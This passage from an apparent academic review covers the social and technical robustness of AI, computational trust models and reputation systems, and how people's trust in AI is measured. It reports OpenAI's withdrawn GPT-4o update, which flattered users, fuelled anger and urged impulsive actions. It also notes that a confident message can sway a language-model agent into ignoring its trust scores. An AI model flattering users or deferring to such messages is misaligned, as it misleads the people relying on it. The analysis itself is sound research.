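Other disturbances change how people use the output without changing the output itself. The user's knowledge matters when a radiologist and a junior doctor see the same score but only the radiologist knows the alarm threshold. Time pressure matters when a doctor with three minutes per patient reads the score but not the warning below it. Workplace rules can lead people to rely on the model too much or too little. If a hospital demands a written reason for every decision to overrule the model, tired staff will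 accept bad advice. Khashu (2026), in *Operationalizing trustworthy artificial intelligence in clinical and operational workflows*, recommends letting clinicians contest a model's advice without penalty, and warns that they may trust a poor model too much when their institution mandates it. People also change their behaviour after an error. If the model misses a case that everyone on the ward hears about, staff may ignore its alarms for weeks, including the kinds it gets right.

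Tests with reworded prompts can detect the problem in the chest pain example, but not the one in the example of the doctor in a hurry. If an engineer reruns the model on stored images after the staff have lost patience with it, it will still flag 90 of 100 cases, as it did before. Khashu's paper is conceptual and contains no data, so it supports the claim that such effects are plausible but doesn't show how large they are. Measuring their size requires controlled studies with users.

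Disturbances that act after the output can also affect later inputs. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) describes how a system's outputs influence people's decisions and incentives, which then alter the data the system receives. If doctors order fewer follow-up scans for patients with low scores, the hospital will collect fewer images of the cases the model missed, and the next version will have fewer of them to train on.

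### Usability, acceptance, fairness and resilience

Usability is how easily people can operate a system. Staff can dismiss the district hospital's alarm with one click, which may make it very usable but is also part of the problem.

Acceptance is people's willingness to adopt or keep a system. Weingart quotes a description from the 2001 book that draws "a fine but important distinction" between robustness and acceptability. The same distinction is needed for AI, because staff can welcome a system while its results get worse, or resent one that keeps working well.

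Social robustness is harder to distinguish from fairness. COHUBICOL (2021), a blog post from a research project on law and computing, extends robustness to decisions that treat citizens arbitrarily or with systemic bias. It suggests that a system may be robust if its developers considered potentially unfair outcomes together with the people who would suffer them, and if those people can contest its decisions. This merges fairness, which compares how different people are treated, with robustness, which compares a result before and after a disturbance. Suppose that every hospital using a model treats 90 of 100 younger patients on the same day but only 70 of 100 older ones. The result may well be unfair, but it is stable. If the rate in one hospital then falls to 50 for both groups, the gap between them has gone, but the system has turned out to be fragile. The two ideas overlap when the disturbance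 is a change in who the user is. For example, a chatbot that helps native speakers but misleads everyone else is both unfair and fragile.

A society's resilience to AI is its ability to absorb the shocks AI causes and recover from them. One test is whether an election authority can keep the public's confidence during a wave of faked videos. A society could be resilient even if a chatbot were socially fragile, partly because people had learned to ignore it.

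### Four hospitals

If technical and social robustness are different properties, a system should be able to have both, either one alone, or neither. The pneumonia model can illustrate all four cases. As before, the numbers are invented, the city hospital's 92 and 88 are the baseline, and a loss of more than five points counts as failure.

| Hospital | What happens to an image | Cases flagged, of 100 | Patients treated the same day, of 100 | Technically | Socially |
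|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | A duty radiologist gets the alarm and phones the ward | 90 | 85 | Robust | Robust |
| District | Night staff click past the alarm | 90 | 61 | Robust | Fragile |
| East | The scanner is very old, but the software warns of poor images and a radiologist reads them within the hour | 71 | 86 | Fragile | Robust |
| South | The scanner is equally old, with no warning and no second reading | 71 | 52 | Fragile | Fragile |

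Khashu recommends that systems warn of inputs unlike those they were built for and, when performance drops, switch to a mode that leaves people in control. East does roughly this, but the protection depends on the radiologist's time. If she leaves and the hospital can't replace her, the treatment rate may fall to South's level, so the director has to decide whether a staff shortage is one of the disturbances the claim covers.

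East also shows a weakness in the concept. The hospital might treat 86 of 100 patients even without a model. If so, the result would stay the same whatever happened to the model, and the vendor would deserve no credit for that. This is another reason to find out what the treatment rate was before the model arrived, or what it is in similar wards that don't use it.

The distinction can still affect a purchase. On these figures, a model that coped with South's scanner would bring South only to 61, the district hospital's figure, while adopting East's warning and second reading would bring South to 86. A director who had seen only the outputs would probably buy that model.

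### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what the company knew beforehand.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, rewarding the model for the kind of answer users had liked. According to OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

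OpenAI then tested the update on stored questions about mathematics, coding, personality and other matters, and the results generally looked good. It also tried the update on a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they had not been explicitly asked to look for sycophancy, and none of the launch checks tested for it. OpenAI released the update because of the users' positive response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

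By Sunday 27 April, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full withdrawal the next day. It reported that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that this went against OpenAI's published rules for its models. OpenAI agrees that those rules discourage sycophancy.

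The OpenAI update is weaker evidence than it seems that tests of outputs miss social failures. Like the model in the district hospital, it passed its technical tests and failed in use, but OpenAI's tests did not cover flattery. Flattery is visible in a model's answers, so in that respect the update was technically defective. OpenAI might have found the defect by testing the model on a stored set of bad plans, each presented by a simulated user hoping for praise.

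The social verdict is also less secure than the hospital's 61. OpenAI published no figures on how many people acted on bad advice or came to harm, and based its judgement on what the answers were like and what they could lead to. It is also unclear what the disturbance was. An update changes the model itself, so in one sense OpenAI had replaced one system with another, but for users, the tool changed while they kept asking the same sort of thing. The launch also reached far more people than the trial had. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the matter, OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week and admitted that it had paid too little attention to how their use of it evolves over time. Many were asking for deeply personal advice, which the company had not treated as a primary focus.

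The episode shows that adding users to a test isn't enough. OpenAI's trial included real users, but it measured whether they liked the model, and what they liked turned out to be part of the fault.

### Where the property resides

Several writers hold that properties such as safety belong to a whole sociotechnical system rather than to the model inside it. The same argument can also be made about robustness in use.

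1. Robustness in use is the stability of a result that people get, such as same-day treatment.
2. That result depends on what people do with a model's outputs as well as on the outputs themselves.
3. Two organisations can therefore run identical copies of a model, receive equally good outputs from it, and still differ in how stable the result is.
4. If a property belonged to the model alone, identical copies would all have it or all lack it.
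5. So robustness in use does not belong to the model alone. It belongs to the model together with the people, rules and organisation that help to determine the result.

The first premise is a definition. Anyone who rejects it is probably talking about technical robustness, which can be a property of a model. The second premise would be false only if people had no influence on the consequences of an output, as in a fully automatic system, though even then a person decides when to switch the system on.

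North and the district hospital illustrate the third premise, although an invented example can show only that such a pair is possible. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), on AI in public services, draws on work by Selbst and colleagues, who warn against moving a system to a new context without rebuilding the organisational support around it. Khashu argues that many health care projects fail because accurate models fit badly into clinical work.

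A critic should challenge the fourth premise. We call a wine glass fragile even while it sits safely in a cupboard, because fragility is a property of the glass itself. A model might likewise have a built-in tendency to produce good results in most organisations, for instance because it clearly flags uncertain outputs. This is a fair point, and it means some models deserve more credit than others. But such a tendency only contributes to robustness in use. The model at North has exactly the same tendencies as its copy in the district hospital, yet North treats 24 more patients in every hundred on time. A buyer who wants to know whether the result will hold has to look at the ward as well as the model.

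It is difficult to measure the model's and the staff's contributions separately and add them up, because the staff's decisions shape the model's later inputs. *The Social Responsibility Stack* describes this feedback. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that instructions, connected tools and users' working routines strongly shape how a model behaves.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, reaches a similar conclusion from system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with software-based systems for decades. He argues that safety differs from a model's reliability and can be understood only at the level of a system that includes operators, users and the people affected. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, also reject the common assumption that safety resides in the model. Robustness concerns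 stability rather than harm, so these arguments about safety don't settle the question about robustness. But their premise that the outcome depends on more than the model applies to both.

### Who answers for it

If robustness in use is a property of the whole hospital, a vendor can apparently deny responsibility for every failure, for example by blaming the night staff when the treatment rate falls.

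People routinely divide responsibility for things that none of them controls alone. The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, as Urquhart and colleagues describe it, divided responsibility for high-risk systems. Importers would have had to make sure the provider had carried out a conformity assessment, and distributors would have had to verify that the system met its obligations. Users would have had to report serious incidents and suspend the system if they had reason to think it endangered health, safety or fundamental rights. Anyone who substantially modified a system, or changed its intended purpose, would have taken on the provider's duties. The proposal differs from the law as adopted, but it shows that responsibility for an AI system can be divided.

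It is also compatible with the view that robustness in use is a property of the whole system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* considers the robustness of the overall system while allowing individual claims to focus on the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting. The pneumonia vendor could promise that the treatment rate will stay within five points of the pilot's if a trained person receives each alarm and false alarms stay below a stated number per shift. The hospital would then be responsible for meeting those conditions, and the vendor for choosing realistic ones and for the treatment rate when they are met. The vendor knew that radiologists had helped to set the threshold in the city, and it could have asked who would be on duty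 at night in the district. Dobbe similarly objects to calling harm "unintended" when the malfunction behind it was foreseeable.

This arrangement breaks down if one party can change the system without telling the others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many applications depend on language models that an outside company maintains and may update at any time. An organisation that has tested its working routines with one version of a model can't vouch for them after an update. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A developer can't answer for every ward or office that uses its model, but it can be required to give notice of changes, because without notice those users can't answer for their own part.

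### Contented users

A system can also be stable and harmful because people are happy with it. Suppose a chatbot tells everyone their business plan is brilliant. Users of every age and profession keep liking it, even as many of them lose their savings. If satisfaction is the property that must stay stable, this chatbot is socially robust.

Under the definition of social robustness, a property can be stable without being worth having, just as a randomised-smoothing certificate can guarantee that a wrong diagnosis stays the same. A chatbot that gives financial advice counts as socially robust if its users stay satisfied. If the property is instead the share of users who make a sound decision about their money, the chatbot may fail from the start, or it may be stable at a level too low to count as an achievement. A claim of social robustness should therefore give the level of the result as well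 as its stability, and it should rest on a result that someone can check without asking users whether they are pleased.

OpenAI's first response to the GPT-4o episode only partly addressed the sycophancy. The company said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction instead of short-term feedback. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period helps when people come to regret bad advice, but some never find out that it was bad. OpenAI later committed to testing for sycophancy before each launch, which addresses the problem more directly because flattery counts as a fault in such a test even if the user enjoys it.

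This leaves the question of who decides which result counts. An adult may prefer encouragement to accuracy, and a developer who overrides that preference for the person's own good needs to justify doing so. Weingart, criticizing the idea of socially robust knowledge, argues that a new term can't resolve the conflict between what experts know and what the public is entitled to decide. The term "social robustness" doesn't resolve it either. Once people have chosen a result, researchers can test how well it holds up, but those tests can't justify the choice, which needs other arguments.

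## Computational trust

In the early 1990s, researchers who built programs that work together mostly assumed that each program could rely on the others. In his doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, Marsh (1994) expected this assumption to fail outside the laboratory, where some programs would be malicious. He gave an artificial agent, a program that makes its own decisions, a way to calculate how far to trust another agent. He promised "added robustness", since an agent that can tell good partners from bad ones makes better decisions when it has to depend on others.

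### Turning trust into a number

Marsh built on what psychologists and sociologists had written about people. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had described a trusting choice as one in which someone takes a path that may end well or badly depending on what another person does. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had argued that trust helps people act in a world too complex to check. Diego Gambetta, another sociologist, had argued that people cooperate once their trust passes a threshold, which varies with the person and the circumstances.

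In Marsh's system, trust is a number that runs from −1, complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He left out +1 because blind trust involves no thought about the other party, and in his view trust requires some. An agent x calculates its trust in agent y in a particular situation α as

T_x(y, α) = U_x(α) × I_x(α) × T̂_x(y)

U is the utility that x expects from the situation, I is the situation's importance to x, and T̂ is x's general estimate of y from earlier dealings. An optimistic agent uses the highest level of trust it remembers, a pessimistic agent the lowest, and a realistic agent the average. The agent cooperates if the result is higher than

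threshold = perceived risk ÷ (perceived competence of y + T̂_x(y)) × I_x(α)

Suppose a hospital's scheduling program must decide whether to let a courier firm's program arrange the transport of blood samples. If the utility is 0.8, the importance 0.9 and general trust 0.7, the scheduler's trust in this situation is about 0.50. With a risk of 0.3 and a courier competence of 0.6, the threshold for cooperation is about 0.21, so the scheduler cooperates. If general trust falls to 0.2 after some late deliveries, trust in the situation drops to 0.14 while the threshold rises to 0.34, and the scheduler refuses.

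The formulas go wrong when x distrusts y. With general trust of −0.7 and a competence of 0.2, trust in the situation is −0.50, but the denominator is also negative, which puts the threshold at −0.54. Since −0.50 is higher than −0.54, the scheduler hands the blood samples to a courier it distrusts and considers incompetent. A higher risk would lower the threshold further, making it even easier to meet. Marsh found this kind of fault himself and suggested taking trust out of the threshold, which in this example would raise it to 1.35 and lead to a refusal. He wanted the theory to be "obviously wrong rather than imprecise", and it met that standard, because readers can find the mistake by working through the numbers.

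### Trust as beliefs and goals

Marsh treated his trust values as subjective probabilities that another agent will behave in a trustworthy way. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, argue that a probability leaves out most of what trust is. In their account, which draws on cognitive science, an agent that trusts another has a goal and beliefs about the other's mind and circumstances, including whether the other is able and willing to help. These beliefs determine a degree of trust and an estimate of the risk. The agent decides whether to rely on the other based on both, and on how much risk it will accept.

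They accept numerical measures of trust, and the dispute is over whether a number can replace the beliefs behind it. In *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems), Falcone (1998) had already calculated a "degree of trust" from such mental states and used it to decide when an agent should delegate a task.

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that trust in commerce can be reduced to a calculation of risk, and that if trust is only such a calculation, the word adds nothing to economic analysis. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would then be redundant, but deny that trust is only a calculation of risk. They imagine an anxious father who wants to know whether a boy from his son's school might assault his daughter. He asks his son about the boy's character, upbringing and morals rather than for a probability. A theory of trust should explain why he considers these relevant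 but not the colour of the boy's car.

Williamson's position is reasonable for a single decision with fixed stakes, since the father will act on some estimate of the risk, however he reached it. The beliefs matter more when someone can intervene or when conditions change. Suppose two couriers each deliver only 70 of 100 parcels on time, one because his van is too small and the other because he serves richer clients first. A larger van would help with the first courier, and a penalty clause with the second. Before Christmas, when the richer clients order more, the second courier's record will probably get worse even if the first's stays the same. A score based on past deliveries is therefore open to distribution shift, as a model's accuracy is, and beliefs about the causes can help predict the shift's effects.

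Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues built a logical model of trust and reputation on this richer account because they thought numerical models lost important properties of both. But such a model needs much more information. An agent must know something about the other agent's goals and abilities to use it, and a buyer on an auction site usually knows only how a seller's earlier sales went.

### Eight good sales and two bad

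Reputation systems collect such records and make them available to strangers. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) describes them as meant to help people assess a service or another party before deciding to depend on it. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) takes its mathematics from statistics and a social idea from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose "shadow of the future" connects past conduct with future dealings.

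Let p be the unknown probability that a seller's next sale will go well. Before there is any evidence, the system treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After r good and s bad sales, the likelihood of each value is proportional to

pʳ(1 − p)ˢ

This is a beta distribution, and its average, the expected trust, is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is calculated as if every seller started with one good sale and one bad one. A seller with 8 good and 2 bad sales scores 9/12, or 0.75, while one with 80 good and 20 bad scores 81/102, or about 0.79. Both have an 80% success rate, but the two added sales lower the score less when the record is longer.

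The expected value alone can mislead a buyer. In Jøsang and Ismail's example, 7 good outcomes and 1 bad one give a value of 0.80. A seller with these eight sales can therefore rank above one with a hundred, although one more complaint would lower the first seller's value to 0.73.

Subjective logic, which Jøsang developed, keeps the amount of evidence visible. It replaces the single number with three, which add up to 1:

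belief = r / (r + s + 2)
disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

| Good and bad sales | Expected trust | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 80 and 20 | 0.79 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 |

Expected trust equals belief plus half the uncertainty, so the new figures are consistent with the old formula. They also distinguish a seller nobody knows from one with 50 good and 50 bad sales. Both have an expected trust of 0.50, but the uncertainty is 1 for the first and about 0.02 for the second.

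An agent can use the same figures to discount second-hand reports. Suppose a buyer has had 8 good and 2 bad experiences with an adviser, and the adviser reports the same record for a seller. The buyer multiplies its belief in the adviser by the adviser's belief in the seller to get 0.667 × 0.667, or 0.44. Disbelief becomes 0.667 × 0.167, or 0.11, and the remaining 0.44 is uncertainty. Expected trust in the seller falls from 0.75 to 0.67, and the adviser's ten experiences count only as much as two and a half of the buyer's own. If the buyer completely distrusted the adviser, the report would leave it fully uncertain about the seller, because praise from a distrusted adviser doesn't prove that the seller is bad.

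### Passing trust through a network

In a peer-to-peer network, people download files directly from one another's computers, and an attacker can easily spread fake files. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, give each participant, or peer, a single trust value based on its history of uploads. The calculation has four steps:

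1. Each peer subtracts its bad downloads from its good ones for every other peer, and replaces any negative result with zero.
2. It divides these results by their total, so that the shares of trust it gives to others add up to 1.
3. All peers start with equal trust, and each passes its own trust on to the others according to those shares.
4. The peers repeat the third step until the values stop changing.

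In a network of three users, Ann has had eight good files from Ben and two from Cleo, so she gives Ben 0.8 of her trust and Cleo 0.2. Ben has downloaded only from Ann and gives her all his trust, while Cleo divides hers equally between the other two. Each user starts with a trust value of one third and passes it on in these shares. After one round Ann has 0.500, Ben 0.433 and Cleo 0.067, and the values eventually settle at 0.476, 0.429 and 0.095. Ben's opinion then counts for more than four times as much as Cleo's, because Ann, whom both of them trust, has had more good files from Ben. In their patent *Method and system for reputation management in peer-to-peer networks*, Kamvar and Schlosser describe the final values as the left principal eigenvector of the matrix of shares, which means that another round would leave them unchanged.

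In simulations, EigenTrust significantly reduced the number of fake files, but it loses the distinctions that subjective logic preserves. Ann would give Ben the same 0.8 if she had downloaded 80 good files from him and 20 from Cleo, and a peer that has sent her a hundred fakes gets the same zero as one she has never tried. EigenTrust also gives each peer a single value that applies for everyone, whereas Jøsang and Ismail hold that reputation is always from someone's point of view.

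### Cheats

Jøsang and Ismail give a warning example of three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by praising each other and by making honest sales first, which are two of the standard ways to defeat a reputation system. The sale fell through because the buyer became suspicious just before paying.

Discounting is meant to reduce the effect of false ratings by giving less weight to raters with poor reputations. It would have done little against these men, because their good ratings as sellers would have given more weight to their praise of each other, even though someone can be an honest seller and a dishonest rater.

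EigenTrust has a similar weakness. Suppose two more peers, Dan and Eve, join Ann's network and report good downloads only from each other. If all five start with equal trust, Dan and Eve hold 40 per cent of it and pass it back and forth. If Ann gives Dan even a small share, the pair gain more in every round until they have nearly all the trust in the network. One remedy reserves a tenth of the trust in each round for peers known to be honest, such as the network's founders. As long as no honest peer vouches for Dan or Eve, their share then shrinks by a tenth each round. But someone outside the algorithm has to decide which peers are honest.

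Honest behaviour followed by betrayal is harder to stop because the early ratings are true. Jøsang and Ismail propose gradual forgetting, in which each new rating reduces the weight of all the earlier ones. If that reduction is a tenth, a seller with 25 good sales who turns to fraud falls below the neutral score of 0.5 after seven bad sales. Without forgetting, the seller's score would take 25 bad sales to fall to 0.5. However, forgetting also prevents even a perfectly honest seller from scoring above about 0.92, because older ratings keep losing weight.

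Forgetting old ratings also helps only after the fraud has begun, and the fraudster may want to sell only one fake painting. Jøsang and Ismail therefore allow ratings to count for more when the sale is worth more. If the men had built their reputation on cheap goods, such a system would have given those ratings little weight in a sale of $135,805.

A cheat can also take a new name. A seller with 2 good and 8 bad sales has an expected trust of 0.25, which rises to 0.50 under a new identity. An operator can give newcomers a lower starting score, but that also punishes honest newcomers, who may never get the customers they need to raise their score. A buyer who sees the uncertainty as well as the expected value is better protected, since a new identity has an uncertainty of 1. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this problem by assuming that the system can authenticate its users and that nobody can change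 identity.

### Robots that estimate trust

In robotics, where the other party is often a person, Vinanzi and colleagues use "computational trust" for two kinds of model. A model of artificial trust estimates how far the robot should trust someone else, while a model of natural trust estimates how far someone else trusts the robot. As an example of artificial trust, they describe a robot that helps someone set a table. If the person keeps dropping plates, the robot can offer to carry the plates and leave the cutlery to the person.

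Marsh wanted his agents to know how much others trusted them, but he saw no dependable way to find out, because others might not answer truthfully if asked. Models of natural trust are meant to estimate this. One such model, OPTIMo, represents a person's trust as a probability that changes over time along with other variables. To check such a model, researchers have to compare it with what people do or with what they report, for instance in questionnaires.

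For their review, Vinanzi and colleagues searched three databases for papers from 2013 to 2023 that mentioned trust, humans, and robots or other autonomous agents, along with the word "model" or "architecture". They found 1,916 records and had 1,429 left after removing duplicates, reviews and early-access papers. They cut these to 438 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 101 by reading more closely. They kept or dropped a paper only when all the reviewers agreed.

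To qualify for the review, a paper needed a mathematical model of trust and an experiment that tested it. The reviewers excluded models that researchers had only fitted afterwards to trust ratings from a user study, because no robot had used such a model to make decisions. They could include a model developed in one study and then validated in a second.

The keywords of the 101 papers suggest that work on trust increasingly concerns collaboration, in which a person and a robot share a goal. The recent keyword "robot trust" also appears together with "decision making". Vinanzi and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers are starting to use trust to control what a robot does, not only to judge whether people will accept its design. They still think the field is at an early stage, and they call for models that can represent reciprocity and the repair of trust after a failure.

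The figure of 101 is a poor measure of how much research exists on computational trust. It covers only robots and autonomous agents and leaves out social networks and cybersecurity, where reputation systems and authentication belong. It also cannot support the reviewers' view that human trust in robots gets more attention, because they excluded studies of what leads people to trust a system.

### Agents built on language models

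Developers now let several agents built on language models divide a task and pass each other their results. Each agent then faces Marsh's question of whether to depend on another, and the older methods only partly apply.

It is unclear whose record the scores describe. A seller on an auction site is a person or a firm, but an agent is a model together with its instructions and tools. After the model is updated, a record of 80 good results and 20 bad ones partly describes a different agent. Forgetting helps if the change is gradual, but after a sudden change the score will be wrong until enough new results come in.

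Copies of the same model also break the beta system's rule that reports must be independent, which Jøsang and Ismail require so that the same evidence isn't counted twice. If ten agents each report one good experience with a supplier, its expected trust is 11/12, or 0.92. But if all ten are copies of one model that read the same web page, they have only one piece of evidence between them, and the supplier's expected trust should be 2/3, or 0.67.

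Finally, a message can persuade an agent to ignore the trust scores it has calculated. Celebi and colleagues found that some models usually follow an authority's false claim. They did not study agents that keep trust scores, but a model that defers this easily might accept a confident message from an agent with a terrible record. A developer could guard against this by calculating the scores in separate software and having that software, instead of the language model, choose whose results to use.

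### Three uses of one term

"Computational trust" has at least three uses, and only one of them overlaps with technical robustness.

| Use | What it establishes | Evidence | Overlap with technical robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents calculating trust | Whether to depend on another agent | Past dealings and reports from others | None |
| Cryptographic authentication | Who or what a party is, and what it may do | Keys, certificates and other credentials | None |
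| Scoring AI models | How well a model does on measures linked to trust | Test results on accuracy, stability, privacy, fairness and so on | Partial |

According to slides by Jøsang (2009), a trusted user in computer security is simply an authorised user, and software can exchange and check credentials automatically. Authentication and reputation depend on each other, because a bad record is useless against someone who can change names. But a valid certificate doesn't show that its owner will behave well, just as the men with the fake painting could have proved their identities and still been frauds.

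Calculating trust between agents differs from testing robustness, though the two can look alike. If a hospital's software recorded that the pneumonia model had caught 90 cases and missed 10, the beta formula would give the model an expected trust of 0.89. This figure describes performance under whatever conditions happened to occur, whereas a robustness test measures the effect of a chosen disturbance. Researchers can also test the robustness of a reputation system, for example by feeding it false ratings, but they are then testing the software that calculates trust, and any software can be tested for robustness.

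Trust scores for AI models often include robustness tests. For example, a developer who reports how much a model's accuracy falls on noisier images is measuring technical robustness, even if the result is labeled as trust.

Whether social robustness has been studied less than computational trust depends on what "computational trust" means. If it means scoring models, the comparison is largely with technical robustness, although measures of fairness and privacy don't fit neatly on either side. If it means agents calculating how much to trust each other, the comparison is with a specialised field that goes back to Marsh, and the answer could be different. Including authentication would add much of computer security, which has little to do with either social or technical robustness. Sousa and colleagues complain about mechanisms that rate a system or a person as reliable, which fits the first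 two meanings but not authentication.

Even with a fixed definition, some papers count as research on both computational trust and user trust. One example is a study that predicts how much a nurse trusts a robot and checks the prediction against what she does.

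## People's trust in AI and their reliance on it

Like Marsh, researchers who study AI users have drawn on earlier work about people, especially an account of trust between colleagues. They have also used studies of operators who supervise automatic machinery.

### Colleagues and machines

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) sets out to explain why one person in an organisation trusts another. It also defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In its model, trust depends on three qualities that people perceive in each other: ability (having the skills the matter calls for), benevolence (wishing the trusting person well) and integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts). People also differ in how readily they trust anyone. Whether someone then takes a risk depends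 on their trust and on how much risk they see.

People can cooperate without trusting each other. An employee may work with a colleague she distrusts, for example, because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her. Being able to predict someone also differs from trusting them. If a boss always punishes anyone who brings bad news, his staff keep it from him because they can predict his reaction. A chatbot that praises every business plan is just as predictable, but that is no reason to ask it to evaluate one.

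Engineers and psychologists who studied automation were more concerned with how operators behave. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named several ways in which the use of automatic systems goes wrong. Misuse means relying on a system too much, for instance by no longer monitoring it. Disuse means relying on it too little, which *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) describes as under-use. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without due regard for how people will perform, and it can lead operators into misuse or disuse. The night staff who click past alarms at the district hospital are an example of disuse. But if the managers bought the model without asking how many false alarms a night shift can handle, that was abuse, and retraining the staff would not correct the managers' mistake.

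*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes real cases of both kinds of operator error. When the cruise ship Royal Majesty's navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Lee and See also adapted the three qualities from Mayer and colleagues' model to machines. Users judge a system by its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone developed it). Purpose is the closest equivalent of benevolence, though it is the developers' purpose rather than the machine's.

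### Calibrated trust

Trust in an AI system is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability at the task in hand. Users tend to accept bad advice when they trust the system too much and to reject good advice when they trust it too little.

| | User accepts the advice | User rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance, a sign of under-trust |
| System is wrong | Over-reliance, a sign of over-trust | Appropriate rejection |

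These outcomes are called signs in the table because they show what users do rather than what they think. A single decision is also weak evidence, because someone who accepts one wrong answer from a system that is right 99 times in 100 may have trusted it the right amount.

Even a correct estimate of a system's reliability may not help a user decide which of its answers to accept. Suppose a model answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 80 right, and a nurse believes that it is right 80 per cent of the time. If she accepts every answer, she makes 80 correct decisions and over-relies on the model in the other 20 cases. If she instead accepts 80 answers at random to match her belief, she can expect to accept 64 right answers and reject 4 wrong ones, for a total of only 68 correct decisions. To do better than 80, she has to notice which answers are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*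 (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) therefore adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and to act on the difference.

Researchers don't always require this ability when they call trust "appropriate". *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* quotes one definition under which trust is appropriate if a person correctly estimates the system's chance of success. Under another, appropriate trust is the share of tasks in which people follow the model when it is right or don't follow it when it is wrong. The nurse meets the first definition and scores 80 or 68 per cent under the second.

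### Why the measures disagree

Questionnaires are the most common measure of trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Ueno and colleagues that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use them. Other studies record behaviour, such as how often people accept advice or change their minds after seeing it. Physiological measures, such as brain activity, don't require the user to give an opinion or make a decision. Scharowski and colleagues mention brain scans that link trust to areas involved in reward and prediction, and distrust to areas involved in intense emotion and fear of loss. However, reading one person's trust in one system from a scan is harder than finding different patterns for trust and distrust. Heart rate can also be hard to interpret, since a passenger's heart may race in a self-driving car because of the traffic rather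 than doubt about the car.

A questionnaire about trust and a count of people's decisions can disagree even when both are sound measures. In a 1994 study described in the systematic review, Bauhs and Cooke gave people information about an expert system. The information helped to calibrate their confidence in the system's reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. People who have confidence in a system may still ignore its advice because they have more confidence in themselves. The measures can also disagree because a questionnaire usually asks for one overall judgement at the end of a session, while behaviour can vary from case to case.

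Behaviour can also look like trust by coincidence. Suppose a doctor and a model each check the same 100 X-rays for pneumonia, and the doctor never sees the model's answers. Both are right in 65 cases, only the doctor in 15, only the model in 15, and neither in 5. They agree in 70 cases, so an experimenter who treats agreement as trust will conclude that she trusts the model quite a lot. If the experimenter measures over-reliance from final answers alone, the five cases both got wrong will count as over-reliance, even though the model didn't influence her.

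One remedy is to ask the doctor for her own answer first and then look only at the cases where she and the model disagree. Raees and Papangelis describe two such measures. Relative AI reliance measures whether the person switched to the model's answer when only the model was right at first. Relative self-reliance measures whether the person kept their own answer when only they were right at first.

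| Doctor | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Correct final answers, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never looks at the model | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 80 |
| Always copies the model | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 80 |
| Picks the better answer every time | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 95 |

Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 report final accuracy, which does not show whether a doctor ignored the model or copied it. The newer measures do, but they require people to give an answer before seeing any advice. Many hospital systems may show the model's score together with the image, so there is no independent first answer to compare with the doctor's final one.

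Questionnaire scores are also hard to interpret. In *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) ask what separates a 5 from a 6 on a seven-point scale, and whether that step is as large as the one from 4 to 5. They also doubt that average scores are much use to designers. If one kind of explanation leads to a higher trust score than another, a designer still doesn't know whether users ought to trust the system more.

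### Four videos and twelve statements

Researchers often measure trust in AI with a questionnaire without checking that it works for AI. The most common one, the Trust between People and Automation scale, is more than 20 years old and was designed for automation in general. It has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, for instance by calling the system deceptive. Its creators, Jian and colleagues, found that people who scored high on trust almost always scored low on distrust, with a correlation between −0.95 and −0.96. They concluded that trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale.

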